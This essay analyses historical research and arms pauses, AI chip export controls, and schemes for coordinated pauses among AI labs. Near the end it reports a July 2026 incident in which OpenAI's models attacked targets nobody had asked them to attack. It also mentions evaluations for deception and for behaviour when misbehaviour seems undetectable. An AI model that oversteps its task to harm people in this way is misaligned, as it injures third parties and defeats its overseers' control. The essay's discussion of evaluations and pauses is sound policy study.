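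The Soviet Union had some reason to doubt the American halt as well. Until mid-1971, a US disinformation operation used a double agent to tell Moscow that America still had a secret offensive programme. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that this didn't affect their government's decision. The operation was still foolish, since Nixon had offered no inspections that could have shown the claim to be false.

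### Gene splicing, 1974, and bird flu, 2012

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, met a small group of colleagues in April 1974 to discuss the risks, and they published a letter in the journal *Science* on 26 July. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes these as giving self-copying DNA new genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and joining such DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer.

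Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA moratorium, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg (1995) recalled that one aim was to buy time for a conference on the risks, which was held at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. The conference replaced the moratorium, which had lasted seven months, with containment rules. Precautions for each experiment had to match its estimated risk as closely as possible, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*.

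Berg and his colleagues could persuade others partly because they were giving up experiments of their own. Berg had already shelved one that would have put DNA from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. Few laboratories could do this work, and most of them depended on public grants. Most academics also had little reason to cheat, because they build their reputations by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed that they had done it.

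The bird flu moratorium was also started by the researchers themselves. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. On 20 January 2012, after an outcry, they and dozens of other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work. They extended it until 23 January 2013, though laboratories with American funding had to wait longer for new government rules.

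On 17 October 2014, after accidents in federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. It lifted the pause on 19 December 2017 and replaced it with a review process. The government could do this because it funded the research, but it could not use funding to stop laboratories that had other sources of money.

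### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute called for a public, verifiable six-month halt covering all the key developers, and wanted governments to impose one if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter. About 60% of the public supported the idea, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026).

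No major lab paused, and Anthropic, Google and Meta all released new models that year. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but the company had not stopped work in response to the letter. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, had incorporated xAI in March, shortly before the letter came out.

The letter had more signatures than Berg's but was much weaker. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who could have stopped training, did not sign. No lab offered to stop if the others did, and a lab that ignored the letter lost nothing. Outsiders could not tell whether a model in training was "more powerful than GPT-4", because OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4. The institute hoped the labs would spend the six months writing shared safety rules, but it had no meeting like Asilomar already planned, at which the people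 concerned would agree on rules and resume work.

The letter may still have had some influence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* places it at the start of a shift in official opinion that led to the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophe. But the success of ChatGPT was alarming governments at the same time, so it is hard to know how much the letter contributed.

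Some campaigners now look to the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s, when huge crowds demanded that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Neither government agreed to a freeze. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that it was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". That seems too harsh on public pressure in general, since fear of fallout helped push Eisenhower towards a moratorium on testing, although he already wanted to stop the tests and had the power to order it.

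### How the cases do on the four tests

| Pause | Authority at home | Leverage over others | Ability to verify | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warships, 1921 | Full: governments owned the fleets | Strong: America could outbuild its rivals | Good: a battleship is hard to hide | About 15 years |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Full | Moderate: public fear of fallout | Good in the atmosphere, disputed underground | Almost three years, then a partial ban |
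| Biological weapons, 1969 | Full | Little beyond example | Almost none | The American halt lasted, but the Soviet Union never stopped |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Over the signers' own laboratories | Moderate: reputation and grants | Informal: a small field that publishes its work | Seven months, then safety rules |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Over the signers' own laboratories | Moderate: reputation, and later US funding | Informal, as in 1974 | A year, then a three-year US funding pause |
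| Open letter, 2023 | None | Weak: public opinion | None | Never began |

Every actor that started a pause could at least stop its own work, whereas the Future of Life Institute had no frontier training to stop. The warship pause did best on all four tests and also lasted longest, but six famous cases are too few to prove much. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention despite its poor verification, which allowed one of them to continue its weapons work.

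### Does the leader have to move first?

Several earlier pauses were started by a party at or near the front. Berg, Fouchier and Kawaoka were among the leaders in their fields. In 1921 Britain still had the strongest navy, but the United States was the country most likely to win if the naval race went on. These cases may suggest that only the party in front can start a pause, since a follower that stops gives the leader what it wants and gets nothing in return.

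The nuclear case doesn't fit, because the Soviet Union stopped testing first, in 1958, and it was probably behind. Time reported that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, passed on a theory that Soviet scientists had learned at the Geneva talks how far behind they were. So a follower can make the first move, but the leader has to join. The joint pause began only when the United States agreed to it, on terms that Eisenhower had set.

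A leader's offer to go first may also look like an attempt to stay ahead. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. America would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the lesson Boudreaux and colleagues draw for AI, that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage.

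Japan, though, accepted a deal in 1922 that held its battleship fleet to about three-fifths the size of the American one. Japan expected to fall further behind if the race continued, whereas the Soviet Union expected to have its own bomb soon, and did by 1949. A follower may therefore accept an unequal pause if it thinks it is losing. China could expect to catch up, since its models are only months behind, or to fall further behind, since it has far fewer chips. Such a deal can still cause resentment, and Japanese anger at the ratio helped end the naval treaty.

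### Can stopping alone draw others in?

Berg's group and the flu researchers persuaded their colleagues to join their pauses. After Nixon renounced biological weapons, the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them but did not comply with it. Khrushchev's halt to nuclear testing in 1958 put political pressure on the United States, which kept testing until 31 October. By then the Soviet Union had resumed its own tests.

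The Soviet Union tried another unilateral moratorium on nuclear tests under Mikhail Gorbachev, starting on 6 August 1985. Gorbachev extended it several times. The United States kept testing, including in Nevada in March 1986, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported. The Soviet Union ended its moratorium in February 1987. By then both countries tested underground, which produced little fallout to alarm the public, and President Ronald Reagan's government wanted to develop new weapons. Eisenhower, by contrast, had been interested in a ban before Khrushchev acted.

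So a unilateral stop can lead a rival that already partly wants to stop to do so, as expected in an assurance game. But Eisenhower distrusted a halt that began just after a big series of tests, and a lab that paused the week after finishing its best model would deserve the same suspicion.

Conditional offers have a better record. Hughes, Eisenhower in August 1958 and Kennedy in 1963 each offered to hold back only if other countries did, and each got an agreement or a working moratorium. A country making such an offer gives up little if the other side refuses, and the offer gives the other side something to lose by cheating.

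### Where AI differs

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. These analogies do overlook differences in ownership and funding. Governments owned the warships and the bombs and paid for much of the biology, so they could stop most of the work by changing their own budgets, whereas private companies develop frontier AI with their own and their investors' money. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

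A pause in battleship building also saved money. Battleships earned nothing, and the finance ministries of all three countries were glad to be rid of them. AI models, by contrast, bring in large revenues, and companies have borrowed and signed contracts expecting much more. Gene splicing is the closest of the older cases, since it later made some people very rich, but Berg asked for a moratorium in 1974, before there were shareholders to object. Genentech, which led its commercialisation, was founded only in 1976. Even so, some scientists were already worried about the drawbacks of caution. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at an earlier Asilomar meeting that safety precautions would delay the fight against cancer and that researchers should accept some risk.

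AI development is also harder to observe than shipbuilding or an atmospheric nuclear test. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Soviet vaccine plants posed a similar problem, because the buildings were visible but the forbidden work inside looked much like the permitted work.

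## Export controls and the states that make the chips

Nobody can easily tell from outside what a data centre's chips are doing, but governments can decide who gets the chips. Leading AI chips depend on companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and each country's government can block its companies' part of the work. The United States has used this power against China since 2022. The other four could in principle use it to start a pause.

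### From design to finished chip

Nvidia, based in California, uses specialised software to design the most widely used AI chips. It sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints them onto silicon wafers layer by layer. For the finest layers, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project the pattern with light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. It also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser patterns.

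Between exposures, other machines, mostly from Japan and the United States, etch the wafer, inspect it and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. TSMC then packages the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which delivers data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

| Step | Main suppliers | Rough share in 2025 | Governments that can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
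| AI chip design | Nvidia | 60% of AI compute sold | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Three-quarters | United States |
| EUV lithography | ASML | All of it | Netherlands, and the United States through parts |
| Wafer-coating machines | Tokyo Electron | 90% | Japan |
| Photoresist for EUV | Several Japanese firms | 90% | Japan |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC | 90% | Taiwan |
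| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, then Micron | 80%, then 20% | South Korea, then the United States |

A refusal takes effect at different speeds along this chain. A wafer spends roughly three months in the factory, so if TSMC stopped work, the supply of new AI chips would run out within months. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC would keep using the ones it has, and the shortage would appear only when it needed new production lines. ASML could disrupt production sooner by withdrawing the engineers who keep its machines running.

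### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for the American controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The act lets the bureau (BIS), which is part of the Commerce Department, regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

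BIS mostly does this by requiring licences. Anyone who wants to send China a chip above a certain performance level must apply first, and BIS can refuse or attach conditions. The requirement applies wherever the chip is, so a Malaysian company that resells an Nvidia server to China needs a licence too.

The Entity List restricts exports by customer instead of by product. It names foreign companies and people that BIS considers a threat, and exporters need a licence to send them American goods. BIS added 140 names in December 2024, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A listed company can sometimes avoid the licence requirement by buying through a subsidiary. BIS therefore introduced the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, which extended the requirement to companies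 at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the rule less than two months later as part of a trade truce with China.

The foreign direct product rule covers goods that never enter the United States. Suppose a Chinese company designs a fast AI chip and asks TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make it in Taiwan. Because TSMC uses American design software and equipment, the rule treats the chip as subject to American law, and TSMC needs a licence from BIS to send it to China. If TSMC shipped the chip without one, BIS could cut it off from American tools and spare parts. That would be ruinous, because American companies dominate design software and several critical kinds of equipment, as CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* points out.

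The United States can therefore block steps in the chip supply chain that happen in other countries, but export control law does not let it force ASML or TSMC to sell a product that their own governments have told them not to export.

### The H200 reversal

The first broad controls, in October 2022, kept Nvidia's and AMD's best AI chips out of China and restricted the equipment for making such chips there. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes ways around them. BIS had relied heavily on a limit on how fast chips exchange data with one another, and manufacturers could satisfy it by understating the speed or selling chips with adjustable speeds. Chinese developers could also use larger numbers of slower chips instead. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker that the controls were meant to stop from making chips finer than 14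 nanometres.

In January 2025, President Joe Biden's government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chip exports worldwide. President Donald Trump's government announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began considering applications for these sales case by case in January 2026. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

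Beijing's restrictions on purchases then held up deliveries, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, and no H200s had reportedly arrived by the time Trump visited China in May. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, received their first chips in August under Chinese import licences. Each had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

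Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced this on 17 November without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip cost about $30,000, a rough guess, the sales came to about 80,000 chips, equivalent to about 4% of the computing power already in China.

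### Renting and smuggling

Until November 2026 a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could usually rent them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closes much of this gap. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

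"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is less than 1% of the capacity of Huawei's large site at Horinger. BIS adds linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work between them. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

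The same rule deals with smuggling. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American or has an American parent company. Malaysia was an obvious choice, given the gap between its trade figures and China's. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on their chip supply. BIS has made it harder for chip factories to accept orders from designers in restricted countries on the assurance that a chip isn't meant for AI.

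It is unclear how well BIS will enforce these controls. House Democrats want records that might show whether officials mishandled an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore case involving Nvidia chips (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Other departments writing an agency's main rule is a little odd, and may mean that the White House had lost confidence in BIS.

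Past enforcement also looks weak. Every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). An export lawyer cited in the article thinks the training may have happened in data centres outside China. If so, the November rule addresses the right problem but is a year or two late.

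### The MATCH Act

Washington has not applied its export controls to Dutch and Japanese equipment makers as fully as it could. In December 2024 it exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands from some controls if they adopted similar ones. This was partly diplomacy, but gaps between allies' controls also cost American companies money, because toolmakers in third countries used America's unilateral controls to win Chinese customers, as The Republic of Agora (2024) describes.

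The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would replace this arrangement by giving allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply the American rules to their companies. If Trump signed the bill around the new year, the deadline would fall near the end of May 2027.

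The MATCH Act mainly targets ASML. According to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026), ASML has never sent an EUV machine to China and the Netherlands restricted some DUV machines in 2023, but the bill would cover more DUV models and limit repairs to machines already in China. ASML earned nearly a third of its 2025 revenue in China. Up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

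The Dutch government strongly opposes the MATCH Act. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it" (Xinhua, *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*, 2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress. The Dutch parliament also sent Congress a letter.

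Opponents of the MATCH Act may be too late. Congressional leaders have attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that one Democratic senator, Ruben Gallego, said the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. But AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the House's defence bill still contained the act on 8 December and that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days.

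The defence bill also contains the Chip Security Act, which is meant to help the government trace exported chips, and the AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

### Rare earths and the trade truce

China also has a chokepoint. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and many other components, including parts of chipmaking machines. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export some of them, and in October it widened the controls, borrowing the idea behind the American foreign direct product rule. The October rules covered some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of the value, and they set case-by-case review for advanced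 chips.

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce within weeks. China suspended the October rules for a year, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, and each side shelved some tariffs and port fees. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, they could agree to extend the truce by only two months, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). American officials at the summit complained that rare earth deliveries were already falling short.

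Both suspensions now end on 10 January 2027. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reported that China's suspension covers certain rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Reinstating the controls could halt production of everything from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets, according to Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026).

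The truce left the main American chip controls in place, and China kept its April 2025 licensing system. Each government can therefore still hurt the other, which gives both a reason to bargain and in that respect probably makes an agreement on AI more likely. However, China's leverage may fade sooner than America's, because mining companies elsewhere can open new refineries in a few years, while nobody outside ASML has yet sold a working EUV machine.

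### What a country keeps after a cut-off

An export ban stops new chips from arriving but doesn't disable those already delivered.

China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, going by Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 smuggled ones made up about a third of the total. Chips fail over time. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips or faulty chip memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If every one of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing 9% a year. The true rate is lower, because technicians can repair or reset many of them. At 9% a year, China would keep

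2 million × 0.91 ≈ 1.8 million after one year, and

2 million × 0.91² ≈ 1.7 million after two.

China would also keep making chips. Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, which works out at no more than about 800,000 H100-equivalents if Nvidia sells 60% of the world's AI compute. Suppose Huawei produces that many and then grows as fast as the world market, in which the computing power of chips sold doubles every nine months:

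| H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, no new chips at all | 2.0 million | 1.8 million | 1.7 million |
| China, with Huawei's output | 2.0 million | 2.6 million | 4.4 million |
| World | 20 million | 52 million | 132 million |
| China's share, with Huawei's output | 10% | 5% | 3% |

A complete cut-off would reduce China's share of the world's compute by two-thirds in two years, even though its total compute would double. The projection depends heavily on Huawei, which may struggle to get enough high-bandwidth memory, and it leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers.

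Even with no new chips, China could keep training large models. Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and usually manages around 40% of that in training. Two years after the cut-off, a tenth of China's remaining chips, about 166,000, could do the job in

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (166,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 7.5 million seconds,

or 87 days. Better algorithms would shorten this further. Export controls alone therefore can't impose a pause on China. They can make it fall further behind, which matters only if the countries ahead keep going.

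### Do controls help or hinder a pause?

Supporters of controls can cite Amodei's point about the lead. If controls stretched the American lead from four months to twelve, American labs could pause for eight months longer before a Chinese lab caught up. It is hard to say how much of the present lead comes from the controls, because American labs also have far more money. CSIS describes the lead as "mere months" after more than three years of controls, which is a modest result.

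The better argument is that chips are something to trade. Take again the game with a leader and a follower, in which the follower gets 3 from a joint pause and 10 from winning, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. The follower stays in only if its chance of being caught is at least 89%. Now suppose the leader sells it chips worth 1 for as long as it complies. Staying in is now worth 4. A cheat that gets caught goes back to 3 and loses the chips, so with a chance d of detection the follower stays in when

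4 ≥ 0.8 × (10(1 − d) + 3d),

which gives d ≥ 5/7, or about 71%. A fairly small reward makes the inspectors' job much easier.

The leader has to be able to take the reward back. If China broke the agreement, chips that Nvidia had delivered to Shenzhen would keep running and help it race. Rented computing power in Malaysia would be safer, because the operator could cut off the customer within hours. Washington could arrange this under the November rule, since BIS considers licences for such data centres case by case.

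Opponents say controls push China into making its own chips. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued this for years, and ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the same about lithography machines. But if China were building its own chip industry mainly because America wouldn't sell to it, America's offer of H200 chips should have slowed that effort. Instead Beijing turned most of them away. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips.

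This suggests that selling more chips now would do little to stop China from becoming self-sufficient. Huang might answer that the earlier bans taught Beijing never to depend on American suppliers again. That is plausible, but if it is true, lifting the controls won't undo the damage.

Beijing's refusal also weakens the case for offering China chips in exchange for a pause. But the chips it refused were a generation old, and Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to smuggle or rent newer ones, so an offer of Blackwell chips might be much more persuasive. The AI Overwatch Act would block that offer for at least 18 months, unless Congress gave the president a way around the ban.

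Distrust is the more serious problem. On 9 November 2026 the United States and China renewed their truce, and a week later Washington filed the rule on remote access. The rule broke no promise, since the truce never covered chips. But *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that Chinese experts had just urged the United States to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder how long an American promise to share chips during a pause would last.

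Export controls can help bring about a pause if the United States is prepared to relax them in exchange for one. Controls that stay in place whatever China does give it no reason to stop and some reason to speed up. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the United States and China did not discuss chip controls at the May summit.

### Could the chip-making states start a pause?

The states that make the chips and chipmaking equipment have no frontier labs of their own to halt, so they would have to act through exports, which each has the legal power to restrict. The Netherlands already licenses exports of ASML's machines, Japan restricted 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in 2023, and Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted customers in 2025. Refusing to supply anyone would be a sacrifice, like the biologist Paul Berg's decision to give up his own recombinant DNA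 experiments. But it would also prevent the labs from getting new chips, whereas Berg's colleagues could have continued without him.

The Netherlands has the strongest monopoly but not full control of it. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so the United States could stop production by withholding them. China can also retaliate. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in autumn 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch backed down within two months. A Dutch embargo would also be slow to take effect, because TSMC could keep using the machines it already has.

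Taiwan could act fastest but is the least likely to try. It relies on American weapons and hopes for American help if China attacks, and it would risk both by shutting down the American AI industry. More than half of TSMC's revenue comes from high-performance computing, which includes AI. In September 2025, Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa during a diplomatic quarrel, but it suspended them two days later.

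Japan has already tried using its position in the supply chain. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, it tightened export controls on three chipmaking materials that South Korea bought almost entirely from Japanese firms. Korean factories kept running by drawing on their stocks, finding other suppliers and starting to make some of the materials themselves. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. The episode shows that a large market share can give a supplier less leverage than it appears to once customers have a reason to find another source, though this is only one case and EUV photoresist is harder to replace than most materials.

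South Korea could delay the production of AI chips by restricting exports of the memory they use, but Micron would then have a strong incentive to expand in the United States. South Korea also depends on the United States. Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to bring equipment into their large memory plants in China, and American troops help defend South Korea, as they do Japan.

| | What it could withhold | How soon labs would feel it | What would hold it back |
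|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines and repairs | Months if repairs stop, years if only sales do | American parts, Chinese retaliation |
| Taiwan | Almost all leading chips | A few months | Dependence on American protection |
| Japan | Coating machines, photoresist | When stocks run out | The American alliance, substitutes |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | A few months | The American alliance, Micron, plants in China |

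If the four states acted together, they would solve some of these problems. American and Chinese customers could not play one supplier off against another, and Washington would find it harder to punish four allies than one. TSMC's plant in Arizona and Micron's factories would still be open, but they also need Dutch machines and Japanese materials. A joint embargo could eventually stop most of the world's production of advanced AI chips.

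The four states could freeze the supply of new computing power, but the labs could go on training new models with what they have. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute, or 14 million H100-equivalents, and if it lost 9% a year it would still have about 12 million after two years. The freeze would therefore be closer to a pause on new data centres than to a pause on training. It would also preserve the American advantage in compute, so it would be unlikely to win China's support.

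The United States would hardly wait two years to respond. The November rule lists penalties for countries that tolerate chip smuggling, including import restrictions and a worse status under American export controls, and a president could impose the same penalties on the four governments. They would also have to explain to their own voters why they had badly damaged some of their most valuable companies. In late 2026 the Dutch government was working hard to protect ASML's sales.

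So these states almost certainly won't start a pause against American wishes, alone or together. They could make one easier to start by promising that, if the United States and China agree to stop, they will refuse to supply any country that stays out or breaks the agreement. As with Hughes's offer in 1921, they would give up nothing unless others accepted. The promise would reassure each side that nobody else could build up a large new stock of advanced chips during the pause, though Huawei would still be making its own. Beijing might doubt that four of America's partners would enforce the promise against America. The four could partly ease that doubt by writing the refusal into their laws beforehand, with the same conditions for every country.

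## Whether the AI companies could start a pause themselves

A lab could start a pause immediately, because its chief executive needs no law, treaty or export licence to stop a training run. But for a coordinated pause, the other labs would have to follow, and nothing obliges them to.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. As of 2026, OpenAI is still competing with other AI companies.

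Anthropic made a more practical offer in June 2026, in its paper on recursive self-improvement, *When AI builds itself*. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic saw little point in stopping alone because it thought this would only change who was in front. The offer resembles the one Hughes made to Britain and Japan in 1921, but Hughes listed the ships, whereas Anthropic named no model, date or length of time and set no rules for starting and ending a pause.

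### How one failed test would stop every lab

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such rules in 2023, in *Coordinated Pausing*. Their scheme has five steps, and most of the difficulties are in the details of how those steps would work.

Evaluators try to get each frontier model to do dangerous things, such as finding security holes or deceiving people. Someone has to decide what counts as failing, a question Alaga and Schuett leave open. If the threshold for failing is too low, the labs will stop all the time, and if it is too high, a dangerous model will pass.

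A lab whose model fails stops training and fine-tuning it, and stops developing and releasing similar models. It also restricts customers' access to similar models already on sale and publishes no related research. Nobody can restrict access to an open-weight model, so labs in the scheme would have to keep the weights of their frontier models private. That would be a big change for Chinese labs, which publish the weights of nearly all their leading models.

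The lab or its auditor notifies the other developers, who pause work on models similar to the one that failed. Models can be similar in design, size, training data or compute, and the scheme doesn't specify how similar they must be. A rival that doesn't want to lose time will therefore probably conclude that its own model is too different to require a pause.

During the investigation, the lab isolates the model, guards it against theft and works out why it failed. It then tries to make the model safer and adds controls, such as a staged release.

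After a pause, work restarts when models meet a safety standard, which might need to be stricter than the one that triggered the pause. Labs whose models didn't fail the original standard will want to restart sooner. If they have spent the pause improving their algorithms, capabilities could also jump as soon as it ends.

The breakout of OpenAI's models in July 2026 shows how such a pause might have worked. OpenAI would have stopped, and Anthropic, Google and the rest would have paused work on similar models until someone understood the cause. Amodei proposed much the same idea when he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. But he wrote this only in September, and no agreement required any company to do so.

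A test of dangerous abilities might not have caught the problem anyway. The models' behavior in July was alarming because they used their abilities against targets nobody had asked them to attack. The scheme would therefore also need to test how models behave when misbehavior appears likely to go undetected.

Labs could also abuse the scheme. A leading lab might dishonestly report a danger to delay its competitors, and a lab that had fallen behind might welcome a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett suggest open evaluations and protection for whistleblowers, since several teams would have to cooperate to fake a danger.

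### Four ways to hold labs to the scheme

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions. Felstead compares the antitrust risk of the private ones:

| Version | Who checks | What a lab risks by carrying on | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Journalists, researchers, whistleblowers | Bad publicity | Low |
| Contract between labs | The labs themselves | Contractual penalties | High |
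| Shared auditor | One auditor, under a separate contract with each lab | A claim for breach of contract | Medium |
| Law | A regulator | Fines | Little or none |

The voluntary version is closest to what labs did in 2026. It is quick to set up, but it lets each lab choose its own tests and relies on public attention, which fades.

A contract is firmer, though a lab could still break it and pay the penalty. Anthropic told prospective investors that it saw more than $30 trillion in potential revenue, so a fixed fine would have to be enormous to matter. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue, and mention that cloud companies could write pauses into their terms of service and cut off labs that don't comply. That threat would matter to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, but not to Google, which supplies its own.

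Alaga and Schuett prefer the shared auditor for the near term. Under this arrangement, one organisation tests every company's models to the same standard, tells all the companies when to stop and decides when they may resume. The drawback is that companies with billions at stake would have to give a single outside body a great deal of power over them. Alaga and Schuett think governments should require pauses by law in the long run, because private companies shouldn't make such decisions without democratic control.

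### Why a pause might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Judges assess most agreements between competitors by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds without considering the reasons, including agreements to limit output. A pact between OpenAI and Anthropic to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

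Arguing that a pause is needed for safety may not protect the companies from antitrust law. An association of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cut-price engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards a pause that protects bystanders from catastrophe, but a lab would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Damages are tripled if the lab loses, and state attorneys general can sue even when the federal government doesn't object.

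The European Union has a similar rule in Article 101 of its founding treaty. An earlier article in Lawfare pointed out that even a mistaken fear of prosecution can discourage cautious companies from working together on safety.

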